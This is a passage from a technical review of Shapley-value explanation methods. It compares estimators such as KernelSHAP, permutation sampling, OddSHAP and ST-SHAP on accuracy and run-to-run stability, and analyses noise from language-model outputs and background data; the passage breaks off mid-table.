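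To test whether ShaplEIG's advantage came from its choice of subsets or only from the flexibility of its Gaussian process, Rundel and colleagues kept the Gaussian process and changed only how the subsets were chosen. Random sampling, leverage-score sampling and choosing the subset with the least certain output all gave larger errors overall, and the last often did worse than random sampling. On the tree models with 60 to 101 features, however, ShaplEIG's selection was slightly behind for about the first 100 evaluations, presumably because it had not yet learned which features matter.

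ShapleyOG, the faster successor, allows larger budgets. Rundel and colleagues compared it with six non-adaptive estimators on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 players, using 30 seeds and budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. The table gives ShapleyOG's average rank by error among the seven estimators, where 1 means it had the lowest error for every seed.

| Task | 256 evaluations | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
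| Film reviews, 14 tokens | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Photos, ResNet, 14 patches | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Photos, vision transformer, 16 patches | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Photos, DINOv2, 16 patches | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Five tabular tasks, 64 to 111 features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Across all tasks, ShapleyOG's average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP, its strongest competitor. ShapleyOG reached the same accuracy with as little as half the evaluations. Its lead was much less consistent on the film reviews, where about two of the other methods were more accurate on a typical excerpt at 256 evaluations. Rundel and colleagues do not know which properties of a task make their method lose its advantage.

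Ranks do not measure the size of the differences or include the method's own computing time. At 8,192 evaluations, ShapleyOG's own computation takes a few minutes for a few players and about a quarter of an hour for more than 60. At 60 evaluations a second, the model takes 2.3 minutes for 8,192 masked versions of a 14-token review and 4.6 minutes for all 16,384. Exact computation would therefore be finished, or nearly so, by the time ShapleyOG is. A test like this is useful for what it implies about longer inputs.

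### Permutation sampling for a robot policy

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) used permutation sampling to explain which kind of input matters to a robot policy at each stage of a task. The policy is a model that turns camera images, joint readings and a written instruction into movements. Each player is one kind of input during one stage, such as the wrist camera during the first stage. The value of a subset is the probability that the robot completes its task when neutral inputs replace everything outside the subset. Each evaluation is a complete simulated attempt that succeeds or fails.

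Most of their 30 tasks have 16 or 20 such players, and computing exact values for 20 would take over a million subsets, each with many attempts. They therefore checked the estimator on three constructed games small enough to enumerate:

- In the additive game, every player has its own independent effect.
- In the delayed-credit game, players from different stages depend on each other.
- In the interaction game, players from different stages have joint effects that differ from the sum of their separate effects.

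Kim and Park ran the estimator with 2, 6, 12, 24, 128 and 512 random orderings, 64 times for each game and number of orderings. In all three games, the error fell and the agreement with the exact ranking rose as the number of orderings grew. At 128 orderings, the number they used for the real robot tasks, the mean absolute error was below 0.03 and the Spearman rank correlation with the exact ranking was above 0.89. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orderings over the whole range, an error of 0.03 at 128 orderings corresponds to 0.24 at two.

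An error of 0.03 is three percentage points of success probability, which is small for an important player but large for an unimportant one. With 20 players, a rank correlation of 0.89 still means that a typical player is about 2.7 places from its correct position.

The outcomes of these games are partly random, so the error comes partly from chance in the results and partly from the choice of orderings. In the additive game, all of it comes from chance, because the order of arrival doesn't change a player's average effect. Kim and Park chose 128 orderings, which require 2,688 simulated attempts for 20 players. This budget is practical to run and accurate on the games, but they did not show that the real robot policy behaves like the games, and its interactions could be stronger.

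### Which estimator wins at which budget

For the same number of model evaluations, the Gaussian-process methods have the lowest error at most budgets from a few dozen to several thousand evaluations. Their own computing time makes them impractical for a small, fast classifier, so the choice is usually between the other estimators.

With fewer than about 10 evaluations per player, there is too little data to fit interactions, so OddSHAP skips its regression and returns the Shapley values of its decision trees. It is then about as accurate as Regression MSR or Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP is a reasonable default at these budgets because it doesn't rely on trees that could be poorly trained. PolySHAP can beat Regression MSR at small budgets when there are few players.

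At around 100 evaluations per player, fitting interactions improves the estimates. OddSHAP had the best average rank in its own benchmark, 1.5 out of 11 methods, followed by Regression MSR with 2.6 and Leverage SHAP with 3.3. Regression MSR was slightly ahead of OddSHAP on text and images but was less predictable. On the cancer data, its error was more than nine times that of Leverage SHAP and almost three times that of permutation sampling.

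Permutation sampling did not rank first on any task in the OddSHAP benchmark. Its ordinary form still has advantages, such as simple confidence intervals and accuracy for players that never interact.

For a 100-token text, 1,000 evaluations (10 per token) take about 17 seconds with BERT, and 10,000 (100 per token) take nearly three minutes. On this evidence, someone with 10,000 evaluations available for one text would do better to change the estimator than to average ten KernelSHAP runs of 1,000 evaluations each. On the crime data, which has 101 features, one OddSHAP run with 11,126 evaluations had about a sixth of the squared error of a Leverage SHAP run of the same size. That Leverage SHAP run would itself be roughly as accurate as the ten averaged KernelSHAP runs, or better.

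### How far the results carry over to long texts

The only text in these benchmarks is a set of 14-token review excerpts. A budget of 1,440 evaluations covers 9% of an excerpt's token subsets, and an estimator that avoids repeats gets closer to exact computation with each further evaluation. For a 100-token text, no practical budget covers a noticeable share of the subsets, and an estimator can infer the model's outputs on the rest only if the model's interactions follow a pattern that the estimator's regression or trees can represent.

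Exact values for neural networks are known only up to about 20 players, because computing them requires evaluating every subset. Nearly all the results for 60 or more players come from tree models, and the exceptions, such as the logistic regression on 100 genes, are even simpler. Tree models favour methods that fit decision trees. They also have few large interactions, and the fixed design, which assumes there are none, did far better on most of them than on the neural networks. Beating Leverage SHAP on the crime data is therefore weak evidence that a method will beat it on a paragraph given to a language model.

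Other comparisons depend less on the type of model. Pairing helped in every experiment that tested it, on trees, a logistic regression, constructed formulas and neural networks. Regression methods beat plain permutation sampling for the same number of model evaluations on the reviews, the photographs and almost all the tabular tasks. The square-root law held wherever researchers checked it, so for long texts one only has to remeasure its constant.

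Each benchmark also comes from a paper that introduces one of the competing methods, and several of these papers share authors and test tasks. The OddSHAP and ShapleyOG papers do include tasks on which their own methods do not perform best. Nobody has yet tested these estimators against exact values on texts of 50 or 100 tokens, since no exact values are available for an ordinary language model on texts that long.

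Most of the benchmarks measure squared error, which a few large scores can dominate, rather than the order of the tokens. Only Kim and Park's test measures the order, and it does not use a language model. The benchmarks with 30 seeds also use a different prediction for each seed, so they measure the average error across inputs. Measuring how much the ranking for one text changes between runs requires running the estimator repeatedly on that text.

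## Repeated runs on text classifiers

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether two runs on the same text agree. They explained each input five times, changing only the random seed, for two fine-tuned BERT classifiers. One labels Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the other takes sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset and decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each task they drew 500 texts from the validation data, and the runs took more than 2,000 hours on an A100 GPU.

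They compared the runs in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs rank the tokens in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also counted how many tokens appeared in the top five of both runs.

### Agreement at each budget

| Method | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: top 5 shared | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: top 5 shared | MNLI: seconds per text |
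|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 subsets | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

Yang and colleagues chose 25, 200 and 2,000 subsets because earlier studies typically used those numbers, and added 8,000 to see what a much longer run would achieve. At 25 subsets the rankings are close to random. Two Yelp runs shared an average of 0.43 tokens in their top fives, compared with 0.5 for two random rankings of a 50-token text. At 200 subsets, two runs on a review typically share one of their five most important words. Even at 2,000 subsets, which took half a minute per review, the Yelp correlation was just under 0.40, the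 study's threshold for a moderate correlation.

The table understates how much computation permutation sampling needs, because its budget counts orderings and each ordering takes about one evaluation per token. Running time is therefore the fairer comparison. On Yelp, permutation sampling reached an agreement of 0.84 in 184 seconds, and KernelSHAP reached 0.63 in 123 seconds. With the extra minute, KernelSHAP would reach about 0.72 at best, according to the averaging formula for correlations. On MNLI, KernelSHAP reached the same agreement as permutation sampling in 70% of the time.

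Which method is better on Yelp also depends on the measure of agreement. KernelSHAP with 8,000 subsets shared more of its top five tokens between runs than permutation sampling did, but its full rankings agreed much less. A plausible reason is that KernelSHAP's regression lets the decisive words disturb the scores of all the others. Permutation sampling would then be better at ordering the many unimportant words, which largely determine the rank correlation over a long review. Someone who only wants the five most important words has less reason to prefer permutation sampling.

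The MNLI timings raise the possibility that the explainers treated padding as tokens. Each extra KernelSHAP evaluation took about 11.5 milliseconds, and one ordering took 5.1 seconds, about as long as 450 evaluations. An MNLI sentence pair usually has only a few dozen tokens, but BERT accepts up to 512, and programs often pad every text to that length. If the explainers did count the padding, KernelSHAP had to fit about 500 scores per text instead of 30 or 40, and 25 or 200 subsets were too few for any text in either dataset. KernelSHAP would then look less stable here than it is on unpadded text. The timings cannot prove this, but someone could check the study's public code.

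### Why longer texts agree less

Yang and colleagues found that agreement between runs fell as texts got longer on both datasets. The drop was already clear at 20 tokens, the length of an ordinary sentence.

They attribute this to text classifiers' dependence on particular words and phrases. A single phrase can decide the label, so an accurate estimate needs samples that include it. Longer texts contain more phrases, so each one is less likely to be sampled, and the estimates vary a lot from run to run.

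The part about variance is convincing, but the part about phrases becoming rare does not fit KernelSHAP's sampling rule. KernelSHAP draws many nearly complete subsets, which contain almost every phrase. The chance that a random subset contains both of two given tokens is 36% in a 20-token text and 40% in a 100-token text. The chance that it contains exactly one of them falls from 28% to 19%, and only those subsets help the regression separate the two scores. The regression also has five times as many scores to fit, and more of the other words vary in each subset. The smaller gaps between scores in a long text add to the problem.

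### Small errors and unstable rankings

Mean squared error, the usual measure in benchmarks, can miss this instability. On Yelp, the mean squared difference between two KernelSHAP runs was 0.00 at 25 subsets, 0.82 at 200, 0.03 at 2,000 and 0.01 at 8,000. By this measure, 25 subsets is the best of the four budgets, even though its rankings are nearly random. MNLI has the same pattern, with 0.01, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01 at the same budgets.

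The regression causes the error to rise and then fall. When there are far fewer subsets than tokens, many sets of scores fit, and standard least-squares software picks the one with the smallest values overall. Two runs then cannot differ by much, because all the scores are close to zero, but the order of the tokens is mostly random. The error peaks when there are about as many subsets as tokens, and falls steadily only beyond that point.

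At large budgets, estimators with similar mean squared errors can also have different rank correlations. Yang and colleagues compared several estimators with a permutation run of 25 orderings, used as a stand-in for the exact values. On Yelp, KernelSHAP with 8,000 subsets had a mean squared error of 0.00625 and a rank correlation of 0.70 against that run, while another permutation run of 25 orderings had 0.00664 and 0.84. The squared error mostly reflects the few words with large scores.

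### Testing the averaging formula on these data

If a KernelSHAP run with ten times the budget were as good as the average of ten runs, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict the correlations in the table above. The predictions below are this report's own calculations, each starting from the observed correlation at the smaller budget.

| Change in budget | Yelp: predicted | Yelp: observed | MNLI: predicted | MNLI: observed |
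|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 200 subsets | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 200 to 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 to 8,000 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The formula is too optimistic every time, most of all between 200 and 2,000 subsets.

The formula does much better on permutation sampling, where a longer run is an average of shorter ones. A correlation of 0.84 between runs of 25 orderings implies 0.17 between single orderings, which can be used to predict how well shorter runs should agree with a 25-ordering run. Yang and colleagues measured this agreement for runs of 2, 3 and 5 orderings. On Yelp the formula predicts 0.50, 0.57 and 0.66, and they observed 0.52, 0.60 and 0.69. On MNLI it predicts 0.38, 0.45 and 0.53, and they observed 0.41, 0.47 and 0.55. The formula therefore still works when applied to ranks instead of scores, so the shortfall must have something to do with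 KernelSHAP.

The most likely cause is that texts of very different lengths all get the same number of subsets. Suppose that half the reviews are short enough for two 200-subset runs to correlate at 0.32, and the other half are so long that the runs do not correlate at all. The average would be 0.16, which matches the observed value. Using 2,000 subsets would raise the correlation for the short reviews to 0.82. If the long reviews still had too few subsets to gain much, the new average would be 0.41, close to the observed 0.37. Permutation sampling avoids most of this problem because 25 orderings measure every token 25 times, however long the text is.

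A shared bias may also contribute. If two methods differ only by random noise, the correlation between them should be the square root of the product of their own run-to-run correlations. For KernelSHAP with 200 subsets and permutation sampling with 25 orderings, the predicted correlation on Yelp is 0.37, but the observed correlation was 0.24. KernelSHAP runs at that budget agree with one another more than their agreement with permutation sampling would suggest, although the mixture of text lengths could produce part of the gap. With 8,000 subsets, the predicted correlation is 0.73 and the observed one is 0.70, so the two methods are converging on the same attributions.

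The study made only single runs of different sizes, so it did not measure the effect of averaging ten KernelSHAP runs of 200 subsets each. The average of ten such runs might well agree with the average of ten others at 0.66, but on a review with more than 200 tokens, both averages would share the same bias.

The formula gives a usable forecast for permutation sampling. Reaching a rank correlation of 0.95 between averages would take 4 runs of 25 orderings on Yelp (about 12 minutes per review) and 7 runs on MNLI (about 15 minutes per sentence pair).

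### Newer and larger models

The study appeared in 2023, when BERT was already five years old. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), the first author's doctoral dissertation, reprints the experiment with the same BERT models. Since 2023, other work, such as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), has repeated runs across seeds on tabular models. There is less evidence on current language models, and much of it concerns units larger than tokens.

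The closest match is a check in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), where the players are worked examples in a language model's prompt. Rankings from two independent sets of 10 orderings correlated at 0.73. The BERT figures above imply a correlation of 0.68 for runs of 10 orderings on Yelp and 0.55 on MNLI. Permutation sampling is therefore about as noisy on the larger model as on BERT, as far as one can compare examples with tokens.

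Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, score each token of a prompt by how much the language model's answer changes when tokens are missing. They acknowledge that the scores may vary slightly between runs and call for studies of stability, but do not measure the variation. Their accuracy test suggests that it could be considerable for long prompts. They always evaluate the subsets that leave out exactly one token, then add a random share of the others. A small share added noise with little gain in accuracy, and the estimates improved clearly only once the share reached about 40% of all subsets. For 20 tokens, that is about 420,000 answers from the model.

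*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) later applied the idea to the tools that an AI agent can call, such as a calculator or a stock-price lookup. It reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.945 between runs, from three runs on each of nine prompts with GPT-4o-mini. The expected tool scored highest every time. But the experiment had only three tools, which have eight subsets. The procedure already evaluates six of them, so evaluating the other two would have made sampling unnecessary.

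Cosine similarity can also stay high despite large changes in the scores when one score dominates. In the calculator example, the calculator's score ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 between runs. If the other two tools split the remainder equally, the cosine similarity between those extremes is still 0.97. A similarity of 0.945 can therefore occur even when scores change substantially, and it offers little guidance for a prompt with 100 tokens.

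Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual filings from 0 to 10. They treated each of the six or seven sections of risk disclosures as one player. This gives at most 128 subsets, so they evaluated them all instead of sampling, and repeated the calculation 30 times. The variation between runs comes from the model, which can give a different rating to the same text.

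For Silicon Valley Bank's filing, the sections on credit risk (4.04) and market and liquidity risk (2.75) kept their ranks in all 30 runs. Three other sections had average scores of 1.02, 1.01 and 0.96. In a single run, these were on average 0.97, 0.67 and 1.03 places away from their ranks in the averaged map. Shuffling three items at random gives 1, 0.67 and 1. A single run therefore gives practically no information about the order of those three sections, even with no sampling error. Chen and Guo consider this acceptable because the scores are so close, which is reasonable for six sections, but a long text split into tokens has many more near-ties.

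Some studies average over many inputs instead of repeating runs on one. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect five language models. It evaluated 200 subsets of the adjectives for each of 285 questions, or 57,000 calls per model. The adjectives with the largest effects stood out, while those in the middle of the ranking had noisier estimates. With two subsets per adjective, the attributions for any one question are likely to be poor, but averaging over hundreds of questions can still give a good estimate of an adjective's typical effect, which was the study's aim.

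Some indirect evidence suggests that larger models have steadier attributions. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compared the top five tokens before and after a small change to the text. The average overlap was about 0.6 for BERT and RoBERTa, and 0.85 to 0.89 for Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Overlap here is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, so 0.6 means nearly four shared tokens out of five. The test removed one token at a time, without random sampling, so it measures sensitivity to the wording rather than to the seed. Larger models might also need fewer samples if their outputs depend less on single words, but confirming this would take an experiment like the one on BERT.

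### Making every run identical

Perfect agreement between runs is easy to get and proves little by itself. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) gave SHAP a perfect score for consistency on two deterministic detectors. LIME, another method that fits a simple model to masked texts, scored lower because it draws a new random set of masked texts for each run. Fixing the random seed would make any method in the table above perfectly consistent, including KernelSHAP with 25 subsets. Yang and colleagues' explainer, which predicts scores directly, is also deterministic once trained.

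*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) offers a less arbitrary way to remove the randomness from KernelSHAP. It groups the subsets into layers. Layer 1 contains the subsets with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. The SHAP library fills layers in order at first, then samples from all the remaining ones. The paper's variant, ST-SHAP, keeps filling layers in order until the budget is too small to complete the next one, and samples only within that layer.

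With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, the library includes the 240 subsets in layers 1 and 2 and draws 960 at random. ST-SHAP also includes all 910 subsets in layer 3, which leaves 50 random draws from layer 4. If the budget is exactly enough to complete a layer, nothing is random and every run is the same.

Kelodjou and colleagues tested this on eight tabular datasets, limiting explanations to the four most important features. They explained each of 10 inputs per dataset 20 times, and measured stability as the number of features that appear in all 20 explanations divided by the number that appear in any. With a budget of 200, the library's KernelSHAP scored 0.74 on one input from a dried-bean dataset. ST-SHAP scored 1.0 whenever the budget completed a layer, and its attributions were generally about as close to the exact SHAP values as the library's.

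The price is that the error no longer varies, so repeating the run cannot reveal or reduce it. This is clearest when one uses layer 1 alone, which takes only $2n$ evaluations. Each feature's score is then

$$\phi_j=\tilde\phi_j+\frac1n\Bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_i\tilde\phi_i\Bigr),$$

where $\tilde\phi_j$ is the average of the feature's effect when added first and its effect when added last. The second term divides whatever is missing from the total equally among all the features, including those that do nothing.

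Suppose the earlier review, in which any one of 20 words of praise is enough for an output of 1, has 100 words. A word of praise has an effect of 1 when added first and 0 when added last, so $\tilde\phi$ is 0.5 for each word of praise and 0 for each of the 80 neutral words. These estimates add up to 10 instead of 1, so the formula subtracts 0.09 from each, leaving 0.41 for words of praise and −0.09 for neutral words. The exact values are 0.05 and 0. Every run would return these same estimates, with praise scored at about eight times its exact value and every neutral word marked as lowering the output.

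Layer 1 did better than that on the five tabular datasets small enough for exact computation. Its average rank agreement with the exact values (Kendall's correlation) ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 across datasets and models. The sizes of the scores were less reliable. On the bean data with one type of model, and on credit-card data with another, the layer 1 scores were on average no better than giving every feature the same score. These datasets have 12 to 23 features, and Kelodjou and colleagues did not test text.

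ST-SHAP is fully deterministic only at budgets that complete whole layers, and for longer inputs these budgets are far apart. For 100 tokens, layer 1 takes 200 evaluations, layers 1 and 2 together take 10,100, and adding layer 3 brings the total to 333,500. At 60 evaluations a second, these take about 3 seconds, 3 minutes and an hour and a half. A budget between two of these totals brings back some of the randomness.

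## Randomness in model outputs and in replacement values

ST-SHAP's fixed choice of subsets makes runs identical only if the model gives the same output whenever it sees the same masked input. Many models do not. Chen and Guo evaluated every subset, but their scores still changed between runs because GPT-5.2 rated the same text differently. Run-to-run differences can come from three sources:

- Subsets: each run evaluates a different random selection of them.
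- Replacement values: the run fills in absent features with random draws, for example from other rows of the training data.
- Model output: the model gives different outputs for identical inputs, as a language model does when it samples its answer.

In Yang and colleagues' BERT experiments, only the choice of subsets was random, because a padding token replaced every absent token and a classifier's output is essentially fixed. A chatbot's outputs also vary at random, and explanations of tabular models usually draw replacement values at random. Varying one source of randomness while holding the others fixed shows how much that source contributes. Both the subsets of tools and GPT-4o-mini's answers varied between Horovicz's three AgentSHAP runs, so it is unclear from the results which of them made the scores vary.

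### How the variances add up

In permutation sampling, a token's change in one ordering is the difference between two outputs, one with the token and one without. Let $s^2$ be the variance of that change across orderings when the outputs have no noise. *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* defines this quantity as a player's Shapley uncertainty. Let $t^2$ be the variance of a single output when the model runs repeatedly on the same subset. If a run draws each output $r$ times and uses the mean, each mean has variance $t^2/r$, and the difference between two independent means has twice that. Over $m$ orderings with fresh outputs, the token's score has variance

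$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)=\frac{1}{m}\left(s^2+\frac{2t^2}{r}\right).$$

Random replacement values add to $t^2$ in the same way if the run draws new ones for every output.

With a budget of $B=mr$ draws per token, the variance is $(rs^2+2t^2)/B$. Drawing each output $r$ times leaves the noise term $2t^2/B$ unchanged but multiplies the ordering term by $r$, so it is best to draw each output once. A new ordering averages out the output noise as well as a repeated draw does, and also averages out differences between orderings.

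The table gives the resulting standard errors for the earlier example of a 100-token review, where a word's effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across orderings. Every column uses 1,980 evaluations.

| Standard deviation of one output | 20 orderings, 1 draw each | 4 orderings, 5 draws each | 1 ordering, 20 draws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.050 |
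| 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.052 |
| 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Repeated draws never help, though they do the least harm when the output is very noisy. Kim and Park also avoided them in their robot study, running one simulated attempt for each subset in each ordering.

Output noise matters more in long texts because the effect of a single word usually shrinks as a text grows, while the noise in a model's rating may not. In the last row of the table, output noise accounts for 89% of the variance of a score estimated from 20 orderings.

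Noise also reduces the benefit of pairing an ordering with its reverse. For "good" in "not very good", a reversed pair has 28 times less variance than two independent orderings. If each output also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the advantage falls to a factor of about 6, because pairing doesn't cancel the noise. Mayer and Wüthrich's test for interactions also stops working, because two well-determined paired estimates can disagree even if no group of three tokens interacts.

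The preference for new orderings assumes that a repeated draw costs as much as a new subset. That may not be so for a long prompt with a short answer, since most of the computation goes into reading the prompt, and one reading can serve several answers. If each extra answer costs a fraction $c$ of the first, the best number of draws is

$$r=\frac{t}{s}\sqrt{\frac{2(1-c)}{c}}.$$

With $c=0.1$, this gives about eight draws when the output noise is twice as large as the variation between orderings, and one draw when the noise is a quarter as large.

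### Language models at temperature 0

Language models choose each new token at random from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, but repeated runs often still give different answers, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical once the lab used software whose results do not depend on how the server groups requests. This software cut the number of requests the server could handle by roughly a third, and commercial services do not guarantee identical answers.

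*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much repeated answers varied in two smaller models. At temperature 0, about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers were distinct, compared with 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every answer was distinct.

Temperature 0 also changes what the scores measure. Suppose a word raises the probability of "yes" from 0.45 to 0.55. Averaged over sampled answers, the word has an effect of 0.1, but at temperature 0 the answer switches from "no" to "yes", an effect of 1. Temperature 0 therefore removes most of the output noise but can make a word's effect vary much more between orderings.

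If the service reports the probability of "yes", using it as the output avoids both problems. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these probabilities also vary between runs, negligibly when they are close to 0 or 1 and significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. This variation still adds much less noise than sampling a yes or no.

Free-text answers must also be converted into numbers, and the conversion can amplify small differences in wording. In an example from *MaxShapley* (2025), a language model acting as judge gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that human readers would consider equivalent. The judge's scores hardly varied when it scored the same answer again, so a harmless change of wording could change the value of a subset by 0.7. MaxShapley asks the judge to score only how well each source supports each key point of the answer. It then calculates the values of all subsets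 from those scores, so it does not need a new answer for each subset.

Averaging several ratings also helps. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate summaries from 0 to 10 at several temperatures. Temperature 0 gave the steadiest Shapley values, though they still fluctuated noticeably. Ratings at 0.1 varied slightly more but were about as stable after averaging.

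### Storing one answer per subset

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, study which of Shapley's axioms still hold when the model's answers are random. They ask the model a question with some features left out, compare its answer with the answer to the full question, and use the similarity as the value of the remaining features. They consider four ways of computing scores from these values, and the table lists how many model calls each needs for ten features.

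| Variant | Model calls | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer every time a subset comes up | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| One stored answer per subset | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of three features | about 64 | no | no | yes |
| Leave out one feature at a time | 11 | no | yes | yes |

Efficiency, the rule about the sum of the scores, depends on cancellation. In the exact calculation, the output for "not good" counts towards the scores of "not" and "good" and against the score of "very". These contributions cancel in the total only if they all use the same number. If the program runs the model again for each score, it uses three different numbers and leaves a remainder.

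In the "not very good" example, suppose each output has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the model is called again every time an output is needed, the calculation takes 24 calls, and the three scores add up to −4 only on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Averaging 25 draws of each output reduces the standard deviation to 0.26 but takes 600 calls. Naudot and colleagues therefore conclude that repeated draws steady the scores without restoring efficiency.

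Storing one answer per subset takes 8 calls and satisfies efficiency exactly, but only for the stored answers. The total is random, with a standard deviation of 1.4 around −4. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.75, the same as with new answers every time. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model look less random than it is. A second calculation from the same store gives the same scores, however noisy they are.

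To make the scores steadier, one can sample the model's answer for each subset several times, store the average, and use it wherever that subset comes up. With three samples per subset, the example takes 24 calls and the standard deviation of each score falls to 0.43. The scores still satisfy efficiency, because the proof for stored answers also applies to stored averages.

The "yes" entries for the dummy axiom need a qualification. Naudot and colleagues prove that a feature gets a score of zero if adding it never changes the observed outputs. When the model's answers are random, the observed outputs nearly always change a little, so a word with no real influence still gets a small random score.

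They also compared the variants by having GPT-4.1-mini, at temperature 0.2, name the most likely disease from lists of 4 to 10 symptoms. The stored-answer scores stayed consistently close to those from new answers, while the leave-one-out scores fluctuated more. But the scores from new answers, which served as the gold standard, are themselves random, and the experiment did not compare two sets of them, so the remaining differences could be noise in the standard.

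In a long text, storing answers changes little, because random orderings rarely pass through the same subset twice. Two orderings of 100 tokens start with the same token 1% of the time and with the same two tokens, in either order, 0.02% of the time. Only the empty and full inputs come up in every ordering, and a single noisy answer for either adds the same error, a hundredth of its noise, to every score.

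### Games with random outcomes

Covert and Lee adapted KernelSHAP to games whose outcomes are partly random. They write the value of a subset as $V(S,U)$, where $U$ stands for everything left to chance. The Shapley values of such a game can be defined in three ways:

- Average the outputs of each subset over $U$, then compute Shapley values from the averages.
- Compute Shapley values separately for each value of $U$, then average them.
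- Average a player's effect over orderings and values of $U$ at the same time.

All three give the same values because of the linearity axiom. Chen and Guo rely on this when they average the scores from 30 complete runs. Their published intervals imply that a single run's score for Silicon Valley Bank's credit risk had a standard deviation of about 0.3 around its average of 4.04. In their analysis of Wells Fargo, the sections on credit risk and regulatory risk averaged 2.16 and 2.11. By the same calculation, it would take roughly 60 runs to rank the two correctly with 95% probability, even if every subset were evaluated.

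Covert and Lee's method follows the third definition. It draws a random subset together with one random value of $U$ and evaluates that combination once. Only the empty and full inputs need an average over $U$, because the regression treats their outputs as exact. Covert and Lee tested the method on two ways of measuring how much each feature matters to a model across a whole dataset, where $U$ is a randomly chosen example. Estimating the average output of every subset first was so slow that they could not run it to convergence. Their method was much faster, and pairing subsets with their complements made it faster still.

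Keeping $U$ fixed for both outputs in a difference can remove even more noise. If the noise in the two outputs has correlation $\rho$, the $2t^2$ in the variance formula becomes $2t^2(1-\rho)$. For example, a replacement row that raises every output by 0.1 has no effect on the differences if the run keeps that row for the whole ordering. *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) shows more generally that the average of the random Shapley values depends only on the average outputs, but their variance also depends on the covariances between the outputs of different subsets. Separate calls to a language model have independent noise, so their differences don't get this reduction.

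The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) describes how economists who study random payoffs also consider the players' attitudes to risk. Tokens have no such attitudes, so the average is the natural target for attributions.

*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed budget between drawing more random outcomes and sampling more orderings for each one. The players are ten data providers, such as hospitals that share a random batch of records for each request, and a subset's value is the accuracy of a model trained on its combined batches. Each game uses a new batch from every player, and the method then samples orderings within that game. The table gives the variance of the estimated scores, in millionths, with the total fixed at 10,000 orderings.

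| Games × orderings per game | Synthetic data | Wine quality data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 1,000 | 11.2 | 62.2 |
| 20 × 500 | 10.9 | 33.5 |
| 50 × 200 | 9.4 | 15.0 |
| 100 × 100 | 7.7 | 11.0 |

Using more games with fewer orderings each was better on both datasets, and it helped much more on the wine data. With ten games, raising the orderings per game from 100 to 1,000 cut the variance by 88% on the synthetic data but by only 38% on the wine data. Most of the variance on the wine data came from the random batches.

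Jia and Pei also tried drawing one pool of records per player and resampling every game from that pool. This uses fewer records from the original data, but any error from an unrepresentative pool remains in all the games. On the wine data with 1,000 orderings per game, going from 50 to 200 games reduced the variance from 13.7 to 3.6 millionths when each game used new records, but left it at about 20 millionths with a pool. The pool was better when records were scarce. With a limit of 2,500 records, drawing new ones for each game allowed only four games and gave eleven times the variance of 50 games from a pool. Averaging repeated runs that share one set of background data also fails to remove the error from an unrepresentative set.

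### Background data in tabular models

In tabular models, SHAP usually replaces absent features with values from a background dataset, often 100 rows of the training data. Different random rows give different scores. To measure how much this matters, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*) trained five kinds of model on four datasets and explained each test case five times, drawing 100 new background rows each time. The table shows how often two runs disagreed for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data and the most affected model.

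| Dataset | Features | Subsets evaluated | Top three features differ | Leading feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 8 | all 256 | 24% | not reported |
| Diabetes | 8 | all 256 | 30% | 6% |
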